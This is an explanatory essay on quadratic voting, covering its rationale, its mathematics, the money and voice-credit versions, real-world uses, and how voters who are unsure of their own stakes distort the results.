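# Quadratic voting and voters who do not know their own stakes

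## The problem quadratic voting is meant to solve

Quadratic voting is a rule for group decisions that lets people cast more than one vote on an issue, at a price equal to the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Voters pay either in money or in points that everyone receives in equal number. Under the ordinary rule of one person, one vote, a ballot shows which side a voter is on but not how much the issue matters to her. The economist Glen Weyl proposed quadratic voting in 2012 to fix this defect.

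Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, illustrate the defect with a hypothetical community deciding whether to spend tax revenue on a park. Ten thousand residents would each gain $100 from the park, and 11,000 would each lose $2. If everyone votes, the park fails by 1,000 votes. Yet the supporters would have gained $1,000,000 in total and the opponents would have lost only $22,000, so the community forgoes a net gain of $978,000. Each supporter could have contributed $2.20, enough together to pay every opponent the full $2, and still have gained $97.80.

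*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) explains why large groups rarely strike such bargains. People who do not mind the park could claim to oppose it and collect the payment, and politicians could propose harmful measures in the hope of being paid to drop them.

The dollar amounts in the example are stakes. A voter's stake is how much better or worse off she would in fact be, in money, if the proposal passed, and it is negative if she would lose. The efficient outcome is the one with the larger sum of stakes behind it, which here means building the park. This standard is narrow because it counts a dollar equally whoever gains or loses it. Posner and Weyl acknowledge that a small loss to someone very poor may outweigh a much larger gain to someone very rich.

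Lalley and Weyl tried the same addition on a real vote, California's Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in 2008 by 52% to 48%. They assumed that gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender voters were 4% of the population, with 0.7% of the population living in same-sex couples. They valued the right to marry at $100,000 for each voter in a couple and $20,000 for each of the others, which averages $1,360 per Californian against the ban. The remaining voters favored the ban by 52 points to 44. Lalley and Weyl valued the outcome at $5,000 for each of them, which they considered high, giving a net $400 per Californian in favor. On these numbers, the stake of the gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender voters was more than three times the net stake of everyone else. All of the dollar values are assumptions, and Lalley and Weyl call the exercise guesswork, but the conclusion would survive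 fairly large errors. The ban would have been efficient only if the other voters had valued the outcome at more than $17,000 each.

People usually call such results the tyranny of the majority. Posner and Weyl point out that the loss does not require one permanent group to oppress another, though people often picture it that way. Suppose that each of a series of projects gives 100 each to two people and takes 300 from a third. Every project passes by two votes to one. If the three take turns losing, each of them is 100 poorer after three rounds.

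Older institutions found ways to measure strength of feeling. The Spartan assembly voted by shouting, and judges shut in a nearby building, who could hear the crowd but not see it, decided which shout was louder. Modern constitutions rely on supermajority rules, courts and the separation of powers. Posner and Weyl object that these devices protect minorities crudely, because a group with a veto can use it whether its stake is large or small, so the protection either falls short or causes gridlock.

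Asking people what a proposal is worth to them does not help much, since a resident who would pay $10 for a park loses nothing by saying $100. Selling votes at a flat price, a rule called linear voting, makes people pay to exaggerate, but it can let one person with a large stake outweigh many people with small ones. Posner and Weyl compare a supporter who would gain $1,000 from a project with an opponent who would lose $50. Each vote costs $1 and raises the buyer's chance of getting her way by one percentage point. This increase is the vote's chance of deciding the result, written p, so here p is 0.01. A vote is worth p times the stake, or $10 to the supporter and 50 cents to the opponent, so she buys many votes and he buys none. If there are thirty opponents like him, the project still goes ahead, even though their combined loss of $1,500 exceeds her gain.

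### The rule and its price

Under quadratic voting, voters still buy votes, but at a different price. A voter can buy as many votes as she likes, for or against a proposal, and the proposal passes if the votes for it exceed the votes against.

| Votes on one issue | Total cost | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 8 | 64 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |
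| 16 | 256 | 31 |

In quadratic voting, the first few votes cost little, so people with small stakes have a reason to take part. Each further vote costs more than the one before, so voters with intense preferences soon find it too expensive to buy more. Under certain assumptions about what voters know, a person with twice the stake buys twice as many votes, so the side with the larger total stake wins.

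To check this against the supporter and her thirty opponents, suppose p stays at 0.01 for everyone. Her best purchase is 5 votes, and each opponent's is a quarter of a vote, since the theory allows fractions. The opponents cast 7.5 votes in total and stop the project, as they should. If there were only ten opponents, whose losses add up to $500, they would cast 2.5 votes and she would win. The outcome depends on both the number of people on each side and how much each person has at stake.

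The amount a voter spends does not measure how much she values the proposal. The supporter pays $25 for her 5 votes on a project worth $1,000 to her because she is buying only a small change in the odds that it passes. Votes are informative only when compared between voters. In Posner and Weyl's example, a man buys sixteen votes and a woman buys eight. We can infer that he values the project twice as much as she does, but not how many dollars more.

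### Money or voice credits

In the original version voters pay in money, and the receipts go back to them. Posner and Weyl describe a town of 1,000 people in which a vote brings in $10,000. Everyone receives $10, so a resident who spent $9 on three votes ends up a dollar ahead even if her side loses. Lalley and Weyl's formal version divides each voter's payment equally among all the others. With N voters, of whom voter i buys vᵢ votes, her net payment is

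vᵢ² − (1/(N − 1)) × (the sum of vⱼ² over every other voter j).

If three people buy 3, 2 and 1 votes, they pay $9, $4 and $1. Each gets back half of what the other two paid, so the first gets $2.50, the second $5 and the third $6.50. The refunds add up to the $14 they paid, and no money leaves the group. Nobody can raise her own refund by voting differently, so the refund does not affect how many votes she wants.

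When voters buy votes with money, their wealth affects how many they buy. A rich voter and a poor one may care equally about a park yet differ greatly in what they would pay for it. The other version replaces money with voice credits, an equal budget of points that each voter spreads over several issues. The number of credits used on an issue is the square of the number of votes cast on it, so a voter with a hundred credits can cast ten votes on one issue, five on each of four, or one on each of a hundred. The credits have no use outside the ballot, but voters are careful with them because credits spent on one issue are not available for the next.

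Lalley and Weyl (2018) analyze this version in a later paper, also titled *Quadratic Voting*. They assume that society regards the distribution of credits as fair, and that there are many issues, each minor enough that a saved credit is worth about the same to a voter however she votes now. Stakes are then measured in credits, which changes what the totals mean. If every issue matters enormously to one voter and only slightly to another, the two still have equal influence because they have the same budget. A voter's use of credits reflects how her concerns compare with each other, while in the money version her votes also reflect how those concerns compare with everything else she could buy.

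### Where the idea came from

Quadratic voting grew out of a problem in public finance. A government that wants to supply the right amount of a public good, such as street lighting, has to know what the good is worth to people, and people who expect to pay according to their answers have a reason to understate it. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace the solution to William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions and to the principle that each person should bear the cost that her choice imposes on others. Edward Clarke applied the principle to public decisions in 1971. Under his scheme, people report what a policy is worth to them. Someone pays only if her report changes the result, and she then pays the margin by which the other side would have won without her. The scheme rewards honest reports from people who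 act alone, but any two voters can get their way without paying if both report enormous values, because either report would be enough to decide the result.

Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, introduced squared charges in a tax scheme that gives people a reason to reveal their true preferences for public goods. Around 1980, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser devised a version that uses points instead of money. As Tideman and Plassmann describe it, the government proposes quantities of several public goods, and each citizen has the same number of points to spend on raising or lowering them. The change a citizen obtains is the square root of the points she spends on it, so the points required are the square of the change. The government revises the quantities and asks again until the requested changes cancel out.

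Both schemes settle how much of something to provide. Most ballots instead offer a choice between yes and no, and Weyl applied the squared price to votes of that kind. He and Lalley say he reached the idea without knowing of either earlier scheme. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently proposed a similar scheme at about the same time, though theirs requires the government to know how widely people's valuations vary. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends the money version to choices among several alternatives.

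Posner, a law professor, joined Weyl in turning the mechanism into a proposal for democratic reform. They argued that quadratic voting protects a minority in proportion to what it has at stake, without giving it a veto. They also argued that the taboo on buying votes reflects the harm money does under one person, one vote, and that money would not necessarily do the same harm under a different rule. They also had a commercial interest, since they had founded a company to market the mechanism. By 2018 Lalley and Weyl were more cautious about politics and advised against high-stakes uses until smaller experiments had been run.

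Several governments have since used the credit version for modest purposes. Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives adopted it in 2019 to rank spending bills, and Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block ‘quadratic voting’ by legislative Democrats* (2023) describes a budget of 100 credits for each member. Colorado state agencies used it in 2020 to set priorities for the year, according to *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* by RadicalxChange, the foundation that supplied the software. PDIS's *When We Wish Together We Accomplish Together* explains that Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a public competition for civic projects, has given each verified citizen 99 points to divide among the teams, one point too few to cast ten votes for a single team.

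In *Order Re* (2024), a Denver District Court judge called quadratic voting a useful and lawful tool but held that Colorado legislators' anonymous ballots fell under the state's open meetings law. The Democrats in the legislature therefore moved to a different procedure that spring.

### Votes on unfamiliar issues

Another difficulty in Colorado was that House members were possibly unfamiliar with many of the Senate's bills, as The Colorado Sun (2019) noted. They mostly favored bills that had started in their own chamber. A member who put no credits on a Senate bill added zero to its tally whether she had studied it and thought it minor or had never read it.

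Everyone in the park example knows what the park is worth to her. Real voters have to act on a perceived stake, the stake they expect given what they know, which can be far from their true stake. A tenant may stand to gain or lose thousands of dollars from a zoning rule without knowing whether it would raise or lower her rent. If she buys fewer votes than she would if she knew her true stake, she is underspending.

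Voters who agree about the goal can face a different kind of ignorance, about which option will achieve it. The park vote is a case of private values, in which people want different outcomes because their stakes differ. A town choosing between two sites for a well may be a case of common values, in which everyone wants clean water and the only doubt is which site will provide it. The town would then want a resident who is a geologist to have more say than her neighbors, even though she needs the water no more than they do.

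Lalley and Weyl criticize ordinary democracy for failing to account for "intensity of preference or knowledge", and they offer quadratic voting as a remedy for both. But a voter gives only one number on each issue, and someone who cares little may give the same number as someone who knows little. It is therefore unclear what the votes measure when a voter does not understand the issue.

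## Why a squared price makes votes track stakes, and what the proof assumes

For a voter who does understand the issue, a short calculation gives the number of votes she should buy. Suppose that a proposal would make her better off by B dollars, her stake, and that each vote she buys raises its chance of passing by p. Buying v votes raises that chance by pv, which is worth pBv to her on average, and costs her v² dollars. Her expected net gain is

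pBv − v².

As she buys more, the benefit grows at a steady rate of pB per vote. The cost grows at a rate of 2v, which rises with every vote she already has. She should stop where the two rates meet, at pB = 2v, so she buys

v = pB/2.

She pays v², which is p²B²/4. The votes are worth pB × pB/2 = p²B²/2 to her, so her net gain is also p²B²/4. If the proposal would harm her, B is negative and she buys votes against it by the same formula.

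This example uses p = 0.1, which is far higher than in any large election but makes the arithmetic easy. A resident with $100 at stake buys 5 votes for $25. They raise her chance of getting her way by 50 percentage points, which is worth $50, so on average she comes out $25 ahead. With 4 or 6 votes she would be only $24 ahead. Each vote is worth $10 to her, so she buys the fifth, which adds $9 to her bill, but not the sixth, which would add $11. Her neighbor, with $10 at stake, buys half a vote for $0.25 and comes out $0.25 ahead on average.

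Her stake and her number of votes are both ten times her neighbor's, but her payment is a hundred times his. An organizer who added up the money on each side instead of the votes would give large stakes far too much weight.

If all N voters act on the same p, the total number of votes for the proposal, minus the votes against it, is

V = (p/2) × (B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N).

Since p is positive, V is positive exactly when the sum of the stakes is positive, so the proposal passes when passing it is efficient. This holds whatever the size of p. With p at one in ten thousand, the resident would buy 0.005 votes and her neighbor 0.0005, which is still a ratio of ten to one. Lalley and Weyl write the stake as 2u instead of B, so in their papers the formula is v = pu.

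### Why the exponent must be two

A price that rises in some other way breaks the proportion between stakes and votes. Suppose that v votes cost v raised to the power a, where a is greater than 1. The cost then grows at a rate of a × v^(a−1), and setting this equal to pB gives

v = (pB/a)^(1/(a−1)).

Votes therefore grow with the stake raised to the power 1/(a − 1), which equals 1 only when a is 2. If one supporter would gain $100 and each opponent would lose $10, an efficient rule makes ten opponents exactly as strong as the supporter.

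| Exponent a | Votes grow in proportion to | $10 opponents who match one $100 supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | the tenth power of the stake | 10 billion |
| 1.5 | the square of the stake | 100 |
| 2 | the stake | 10 |
| 3 | the square root of the stake | 3.2 |
| 11 | the tenth root of the stake | 1.3 |
| Very large | nothing: everyone buys about one vote | 1 |

Under a cubic price with p = 0.1, the supporter buys 1.83 votes and each opponent buys 0.58. Four opponents together cast 2.31 votes and defeat a proposal worth $100 to her, to avoid losing $40 in total. An exponent of 1.5 has the opposite problem, because the supporter outvotes fifty opponents who would together lose $500.

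At a flat price of c dollars per vote, a buyer's net gain is (pB − c)v. As long as a vote is worth more to her than it costs, she keeps buying until her own purchases have nearly settled the result. Lalley and Weyl show that as the exponent falls toward 1, the single voter with the largest stake comes to decide the result alone. They note that several other economists' models of vote markets predict the same dictatorship. As the exponent rises without limit, everybody buys one vote, which is the same as one person, one vote. Quadratic voting, with an exponent of 2, lies between these extremes.

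Lalley and Weyl also prove that, among smooth price rules under which each further vote costs more than the last, only v², or a fixed multiple of it, leads to the efficient outcome for every possible set of stakes. If v votes cost 4v², for example, everyone buys a quarter as many votes as they would at v², so the same side wins.

For any rule under which votes are not proportional to stakes, the proof constructs an electorate in which the side with less at stake wins. Under such a rule, there must be two stakes, one k times the other, where the larger does not buy exactly k times as many votes. If it buys more, the electorate has some people with the large stake on one side of an issue and slightly more than k times as many people with the small stake on the other. The people with small stakes have more to lose in total, but they are outvoted. If the larger stake buys fewer than k times as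 many votes, the electorate has slightly fewer than k times as many people with the small stake, and they win despite having less to lose in total.

The result concerns a guarantee across all electorates, so it does not imply that other prices usually fail. When every voter has the same amount at stake, the majority also has the larger total stake, and any exponent in the table would produce the efficient outcome. The exponent matters when a few people have a great deal at stake and many have a little, as in the park example.

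Vickrey's principle that people should pay for the harm they do to others is a further reason to expect a squared price. Lalley and Weyl take the explanation from Nicolaus Tideman. Suppose a group is choosing how much of a bothersome activity to allow. If one member pushes the decision slightly away from the level everyone else would have chosen, the others suffer little net harm, because near that level their gains and losses almost cancel. Each further push does more harm than the last. On a graph, the total harm is a triangle whose base and height both grow with the size of the total push, so its area grows with the square of that size.

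### Spending credits instead of money

When voters pay in voice credits that expire after the ballot, they have no reason to keep any. A voter with C credits and several issues in front of her no longer weighs votes against dollars. She weighs one issue against another. Write Bₖ for her stake in issue k and pₖ for the chance that one vote decides it. She wants the largest possible sum of pₖBₖvₖ, subject to the limit that the squares of her votes add up to C. She does best when the last credit on each issue brings her the same gain, and that happens when

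vₖ = √C × pₖBₖ / √(p₁²B₁² + p₂²B₂² + …).

The votes on each issue are proportional to p times the stake in that issue, and the square root in the denominator scales them to use up the budget exactly.

Suppose a shopkeeper has 100 credits to use on two proposals, and p is the same for both. She would gain $3,000 from a parking plan and $4,000 from a new market hall. She casts 6 votes for the parking plan, which take 36 credits, and 8 votes for the hall, which take the other 64. A student who also has 100 credits would lose $4 from the parking plan and gain $3 from the hall, so he casts 8 votes against the plan and 6 for the hall. If only these two voted, the parking plan would fail by two votes, although it would bring her $3,000 and cost him $4.

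Credits cannot be used to compare people's stakes, because the formula's denominator is larger for someone who has more at stake overall. Dividing by it removes the information needed to compare her with anyone else. With p at 0.01, one more credit would be worth $2.50 to the shopkeeper and a quarter of a cent to the student. In the money version, the shopkeeper would have bought 15 votes for the parking plan and the student would have bought 0.02 against it.

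Rejecting the parking plan was inefficient. Those who prefer credits can answer that dollar stakes partly reflect wealth, and that everyone should have the same total influence. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2020) used a related method to measure how much Californians cared about four ballot proposals. They asked each respondent to divide 100 points among the proposals by importance, so nobody could count for more by using bigger numbers. They link the method to relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's preferences from 0 to 1 before adding them up.

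Squared credits level people in a different way, by giving voters with a single overriding concern less weight than they would have if organizers simply added up points. Someone who cares about only one issue would give it all 100 points, while someone who cares equally about a hundred issues would give each of them one. On the issue they share, the first voter would have 100 times the weight of the second. With 100 squared credits, they cast ten votes and one vote on that issue, so the first voter has only 10 times the weight.

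The chance of deciding the result also affects how voters divide their credits. If the shopkeeper had equal amounts at stake in the two proposals, but one more vote were a third more likely to decide the one on the market hall, she would again cast 6 votes and 8. Somebody reading her ballot could not tell whether she cared more about the hall or expected a closer vote on it. Her votes depend on her stakes alone only when p is the same on every issue and so cancels out of the formula. Casella and Sanchez make this simplification in one of the voting rules they simulate.

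The theory of the credit version is less developed than that of the money version. In Lalley and Weyl's analysis, saved credits keep their value for later ballots, so a credit works much like a dollar and the formula v = pB/2 applies. *The relationship between the normalized gradient addition mechanism and quadratic voting* provides some formal analysis of votes that people buy with equally distributed tokens. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) formally define quadratic voting for a single election with several possible outcomes and a fixed budget, which they consider the most likely form in practice.

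Georgescu and colleagues argue that the efficiency results for voting with money also hold for fixed credit budgets in large groups. When people vote with money, each person's spending shrinks toward zero as the group grows, so they reason that even a small budget would be enough. This argument is doubtful because, under their own definition, a voter gets nothing for unspent credits and so has no reason to hold back as the group grows. Voters with tiny or huge stakes would all spend everything, as the student and the shopkeeper did.

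### Where p comes from

The derivation of v = pB/2 assumes that p is fixed, much as a shopper takes the price of bread as given. Lalley and Weyl call this price-taking and trace the idea to papers by Dennis Mueller and Charles Laine in the 1970s. The assumption is plausible in a large electorate because no one person's votes change the odds of a tie by much. In an early draft, Lalley and Weyl observed that few Californians would have considered buying more than 400 votes on Proposition 8, a very small shift in an election of that size.

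But p, the chance of a near tie, depends on how many votes everyone buys, which in turn depends on p. A complete proof has to find numbers of votes and values of p that are consistent with each other. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, supply one for the money version. In their model, each voter's stake is drawn independently from the same distribution, with a maximum gain and a maximum loss. Every voter knows the distribution and her own stake, but not anyone else's stake. Voters care only about the outcome and their money, and they act alone.

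Lalley and Weyl also assume that a very narrow lead brings only part of a victory, which they compare to the chance that a recount would reverse a close election. They then look for an equilibrium in which people with the same stake buy the same number of votes. In an equilibrium, no voter gains by changing her own choice alone.

They prove that in every such equilibrium the expected inefficiency approaches zero as the number of voters grows. Their measure of inefficiency is 0 if the group always chooses the efficient outcome, 1 if it never does and one half if it tosses a coin. Mistakes count for more when the total stakes on the two sides differ widely. The theorem describes a limit, so it does not guarantee that a group of a particular size will decide well.

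Lalley and Weyl state that the simple derivation rests on a false premise, because p is not the same for all voters in equilibrium. It is nearly the same for nearly all of them, and how the exceptions behave depends on whether the average stake is zero.

#### When the average stake is zero

If expected gains and losses balance, close votes are fairly common and every voter buys votes almost exactly in proportion to her stake. The number of votes she buys varies inversely with the fourth root of the number of voters, so she buys half as many when the electorate is sixteen times as large.

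The fourth root arises because p affects the vote total and also depends on it. If everyone buys votes in proportion to p, the typical size of the final margin is proportional to p√N. The chance that the margin is small enough for one more vote to change the outcome is then proportional to 1/(p√N). This chance is p, so p² is proportional to 1/√N, and p is proportional to one over the fourth root of N.

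#### When the average stake is not zero

Suppose instead that the average voter would gain from the proposal. If everyone bought votes in proportion to her stake, a large electorate would almost certainly pass it. A near tie would be almost impossible, so p would be close to zero and hardly anyone would bother to buy votes. But then a single determined opponent could cheaply buy enough votes to defeat the proposal.

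If many opponents were ready to do this, close results would become likely again and supporters would buy more votes. In equilibrium, the supporters' lead is just large enough that only an opponent with almost the largest possible loss finds it worthwhile to overturn the result alone. Lalley and Weyl call such voters extremists and everyone else moderates. In an electorate of N voters, the chance that any particular voter is an extremist is proportional to 1/N², so the chance that there is at least one is proportional to 1/N. The wrong side wins almost only when an extremist is present, but this possibility keeps p above zero and gives moderates a reason to buy votes.

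Suppose v votes cost v² dollars and the most any voter could lose is $10,000. An opponent facing that loss would pay up to $10,000 to reverse the result, which is enough to buy 100 votes. The supporters therefore need a total lead of about 100 votes to deter nearly everyone. In an electorate of a million, that averages one ten-thousandth of a vote per person.

The extremists appear partly because of the model's rule for turning votes into outcomes, under which a small change in the total near zero flips the result. Eguia and colleagues use a rule under which more votes always raise an option's chance of winning but never make it certain. Under their rule, the total number of votes grows without limit as the group grows, so no single voter can afford to buy the result, and the efficient option still wins with probability approaching one.

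Their proof covers any number of options, and they illustrate it with 300 voters and three options. About half the voters value the options at 3, 2 and 0, and the rest value them at 0, 2 and 3. The middle option has the largest total value but is nobody's favorite, so it gets no votes under the ordinary rule if everyone votes for their favorite. With squared payments, it wins more than 96% of the time.

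It is less certain how large a group must be before the limit is a good guide, because the available figures come from approximations, not proofs. For a version of the Proposition 8 example with stakes adjusted to balance, Lalley and Weyl estimate that inefficiency is about 4.5% in a community of 101 people and 0.0045% in a city of 100,001. It is a little more than twice as high when the stakes do not balance. Inefficiency is also higher when a few people have enormous stakes. If stakes are spread out as American incomes are, it can still be several percentage points in a population of many thousands, though it becomes negligible in the millions.

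### Wealth and collusion

Two of the theorem's assumptions have little to do with what voters know. One is that a dollar is worth the same to everybody. Eguia and colleagues show that if it isn't, someone to whom an extra dollar matters half as much is willing to pay twice as much for the same benefit, so she buys twice as many votes. Quadratic voting then still picks the option people would pay the most for in total, but that option may not do them the most good. For that reason, Eguia and colleagues do not propose the money version as the main way for democracies to decide ideological questions. They consider it better suited to groups such as the 300,000 firms in the US Chamber of Commerce.

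The theorem also assumes that people buy their votes separately. Suppose two friends each have $100 at stake and p is 0.01. Acting alone, each buys half a vote. If they agree to act as a pair, each counts the other's benefit as well as her own, so a vote is worth $2 instead of $1 and each buys one vote. A group of M people who cooperate perfectly buys M times as many votes as its members would buy separately.

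In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) estimates how large a conspiracy would have to be to do serious damage in an electorate the size of California's. If its members were the voters with the most extreme stakes and nobody else suspected them, three to seven people might be enough. If other voters expected a conspiracy, they would buy more votes to counter it, and it would need about a thousand members. These figures are rough and rest on results that Weyl did not prove, though he was at least 90% confident in them.

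### What each voter has to know

In Lalley and Weyl's model, each voter knows how large her stake is, whether she would gain or lose, her chance of deciding the result, and the distribution of other people's stakes. Calling these voters "perfectly informed" overstates what a voter has to know about her own stake and leaves out the beliefs that voters have to share.

A voter does not need to know her stake, B, exactly for the price rule to work. Her benefit, pBv, is proportional to B, so if she is unsure of B she can use her perceived stake instead. She can even be unsure whether she would gain or lose, as long as on average she expects one or the other. This substitution is valid only if learning that the vote was close would not change her estimate of her stake. That assumption is reasonable under private values, but it is not safe when other people's votes contain evidence about what would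 be good for her. Exact knowledge matters more for efficiency than for working out how many votes a person buys, because votes based on perceived stakes add up to the perceived total, while the efficient outcome depends on the true total.

Voters don't need to know the correct value of p either. If they all thought p was ten times its true value, they would buy ten times as many votes and pay a hundred times as much, and the same side would win. But their estimates do need to agree, or at least differ in ways unrelated to their stakes, because one side would gain an unfair advantage if only its supporters overestimated p. With credits that expire, a shared error about the level of p has no effect at all, since multiplying every pₖ by ten leaves the formula unchanged, but voters still have to judge correctly how the chances on different issues compare.

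Voters need to know the distribution of stakes mainly to work out p. A voter who knew p from some other source would not need the distribution. The organizers never need it, because the price is v² whatever people's stakes are. This is an advantage over Goeree and Zhang's scheme.

Eguia and colleagues find that their theorem does not strictly require a known distribution either. The efficient option still wins in large groups if everyone knows everyone else's exact stakes. In a choice between two options, it also wins if some voters are wrong about the distribution, provided that their mistakes are unrelated to what they want. Weyl examined several cases in which the distribution is uncertain, and in his approximate calculations the loss never exceeded 5%.

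The assumption that stakes are independent is easier to overlook. Each stake is a separate draw from a known distribution, so a voter in the model learns nothing about other people's stakes from her own. A real tenant who would benefit from a zoning rule may reasonably suspect that other tenants would too, and she may expect a different margin than a homeowner would. Eguia and colleagues warn that their result need not hold when stakes are correlated in this way.

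The model also assumes that voters can work out the equilibrium and expect others to do the same. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that real people would. They argue that equilibrium play is so complex and refined that actual purchases could depart dramatically from the theory, and that social and psychological forces would probably determine most of what voters do. The objection is strongest when the average stake is not zero, because moderates then have to respond to the tiny chance that an extremist exists, and the extremist has to recognize that she is one. Buying votes in proportion to their stakes would require much less calculation from voters. They could use any rule of thumb that led people with different stakes, on both sides of the issue, to buy roughly the same multiple of their stakes.

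## What a voter does when unsure of her own stake

A voter who is unsure of her own stake buys votes according to what she expects to gain or lose, so her ignorance affects how many votes she buys only if it changes that expectation.

Ford (2018), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, compares two people who care little about an issue. One has almost nothing at stake, while the other has a good deal at stake but does not realize it. Ford argues that the second will "underspend" on the issue and save his credits for matters he knows he cares about, and that the theory of quadratic voting makes no allowance for him.

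Other kinds of ignorance have different effects. A voter may be unsure how large her stake is, or whether it is a gain or a loss. She may not know that the issue affects her, or she may be sure of something false. The table shows how each condition affects a voter who would in fact gain $1,000, when p is 0.01.

| Condition | What she believes | Perceived stake | Votes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
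| Full knowledge | She will gain $1,000 | $1,000 | 5 for | $25 |
| Doubt about size | She will gain $200 or $1,800, with equal probability | $1,000 | 5 for | $25 |
| Doubt about direction | She has a 60% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 40% chance of losing it | $200 | 1 for | $1 |
| Unawareness | She has no idea that the issue affects her | $0 | None | $0 |
| Confident error about size | She will gain $3,000 | $3,000 | 15 for | $225 |
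| Confident error about direction | She will lose $1,000 | −$1,000 | 5 against | $25 |

### Doubt about size

A tenant may be sure that a zoning rule would lower her rent but not know whether it would save her $200 or $1,800. If she thinks the two equally likely, she buys 5 votes. That is the wrong number either way, since she would have bought 1 vote if she had known the saving was $200 and 9 if she had known it was $1,800.

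A large group of such tenants can still buy the right total number of votes. If there are 1,000 of them, half with each stake, they buy 5,000 votes. If they knew their stakes, 500 would buy one vote each and 500 would buy nine each, which is also 5,000 in total.

The overestimates and underestimates cancel only because the tenants are right on average. If a tariff will cost every shopper $100 in slightly higher prices, and shoppers notice only half of the increase, each buys half as many votes as she should, and adding more shoppers does not correct the error.

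Weyl reached a similar conclusion about voters who misjudge p. The formula v = pB/2 multiplies p by the stake, B, so misjudging either one by a given percentage changes the number of votes a voter buys by the same percentage. In his approximate calculations, errors unrelated to people's stakes usually do limited harm, but errors correlated with stakes would probably cause some inefficiency even in a very large electorate.

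Weyl also describes an exception in which errors do serious harm even though they are uncorrelated with stakes. If errors shrink most voters' votes to almost nothing and enormously inflate those of a few, a small fraction of the electorate in effect decides the outcome. Quadratic voting can then do worse than one person, one vote, especially if everyone has about the same amount at stake.

### Doubt about direction

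Doubt about whether she would gain or lose has a much larger effect on a voter's purchase. Let q be the probability she assigns to gaining, and suppose she would gain or lose the same amount, S. Her perceived stake is

qS − (1 − q)S = (2q − 1)S.

If a voter thinks a proposal has a 60% chance of gaining her $1,000 and a 40% chance of losing her $1,000, her expected gain is $200. She therefore buys a fifth of the votes she would buy if she were certain of gaining. Because the cost of votes rises with the square of the number bought, she pays a twenty-fifth as much.

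| Confidence in the direction | Perceived stake, if the full stake is $1,000 | Votes when p is 0.01 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| 55% | $100 | 0.5 | $0.25 |
| 60% | $200 | 1 | $1 |
| 75% | $500 | 2.5 | $6.25 |
| 90% | $800 | 4 | $16 |
| 100% | $1,000 | 5 | $25 |

Buying only a few votes makes sense given what she knows. A vote for the proposal helps her if she would gain from it and hurts her by the same amount if she would lose. If she is 60% confident that she would gain, the risk of loss cancels most of the expected benefit.

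A voter's possible gain, G, and possible loss, L, often differ in size. Her perceived stake is then qG − (1 − q)L, where q is the probability that she gains. A resident with a 30% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 70% chance of losing $100 has a perceived stake of $230, so she should buy votes for the proposal even though she will probably lose $100 if it passes.

These calculations assume that voters respond to small differences in what a vote is worth. Kaplow and Kominers give the example of a voter with $10,000 at stake and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result with each vote. She should buy 0.005 votes, for one four-hundredth of a cent. If she were only 60% sure of gaining, she should spend one ten-thousandth of a cent. Kaplow and Kominers expect many people to round such sums up, perhaps to one vote for a dollar. Someone who did that would cast the same vote whether she was certain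 or nearly undecided, as she does under one person, one vote.

### Moving credits to familiar issues

In the money version, a voter's doubt about one issue doesn't affect how many votes she buys on another. With voice credits it does, because she spends the credits she saves on that issue on the others.

Take a voter with 100 credits who would gain $1,000 from each of two proposals, with the same p for both. If she knows both stakes, she spends 50 credits on each proposal and casts about 7.1 votes on each. Now suppose she is only 60% sure that one of them would gain her $1,000 rather than lose her $1,000. Her perceived stakes are now $1,000 and $200, so she casts five times as many votes on the familiar proposal, which takes 25 times as many credits. She spends about 96 credits on the familiar proposal and 4 on the doubtful one, for about 9.8 and 2 votes respectively.

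Her influence on the familiar issue has risen by 39%, although she knows no more about it and has no more at stake in it than before. If many voters find the same issue hard to understand, the people who do put credits on it face less opposition, and the easier issues receive more votes.

Doubt doesn't change how a voter splits her credits if she is equally unsure about everything. If she is 60% confident on both proposals, her perceived stake in each is $200, so she splits her credits evenly. She casts the same number of votes on each proposal as a fully informed voter would, but each vote has a 40% chance of being on the wrong side. If she were paying for votes with money, her doubt would have cut the number she bought to a fifth.

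The credit version therefore works best when voters understand all the issues about equally well. Ford similarly proposes letting people use quadratic voting to divide their influence among a few related topics they follow, such as different parts of health insurance policy. He considers it dangerous to have them spread credits over hundreds of ballot questions they mostly know nothing about.

### Issues that escape notice

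An unaware voter buys no votes, and neither does one who has studied the issue and thinks she is equally likely to gain or lose the same amount. But only the second voter knows there is something to find out.

Ford also worries that interested parties could exploit voters' unawareness. He calls it "distraction politics" when someone draws public attention to scandals and divisive moral questions while less visible decisions go through. He argues that quadratic voting would make this tactic more effective, because voters would spend most of their voting power on the controversy.

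The credit formula shows how this could happen even on an issue that a voter understands. Suppose a ballot has one question about overdraft fees and another about a controversial monument. A voter with equal stakes in both would spend 50 credits on each, which buys 7.1 votes. The banks then run a campaign that persuades her the monument matters three times as much as it does. She now spends 90 credits on the monument and 10 on the fees, and her votes on the fees fall to 3.2. The banks have weakened her opposition to the fees without misleading her about them.

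Under one person, one vote, her ballot on the monument would not have used up any of her influence over the fees. The same is true of quadratic voting with money, unless she runs short of cash. Ford does not estimate the size of the effect, and campaigners on the other side could try to draw attention back to the fees. But he does identify a drawback of fixed budgets that the money version mostly avoids.

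Even in ordinary elections, it is hard to tell ignorance from indifference. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, studied voting in the 2017 British general election. They assumed that voters knew the parties' positions on a few popular issues but might be unsure about technical questions and candidates' qualities. When they stopped assuming that voters were either fully informed or fully uninformed about these other matters, several conclusions about what voters wanted were no longer clear.

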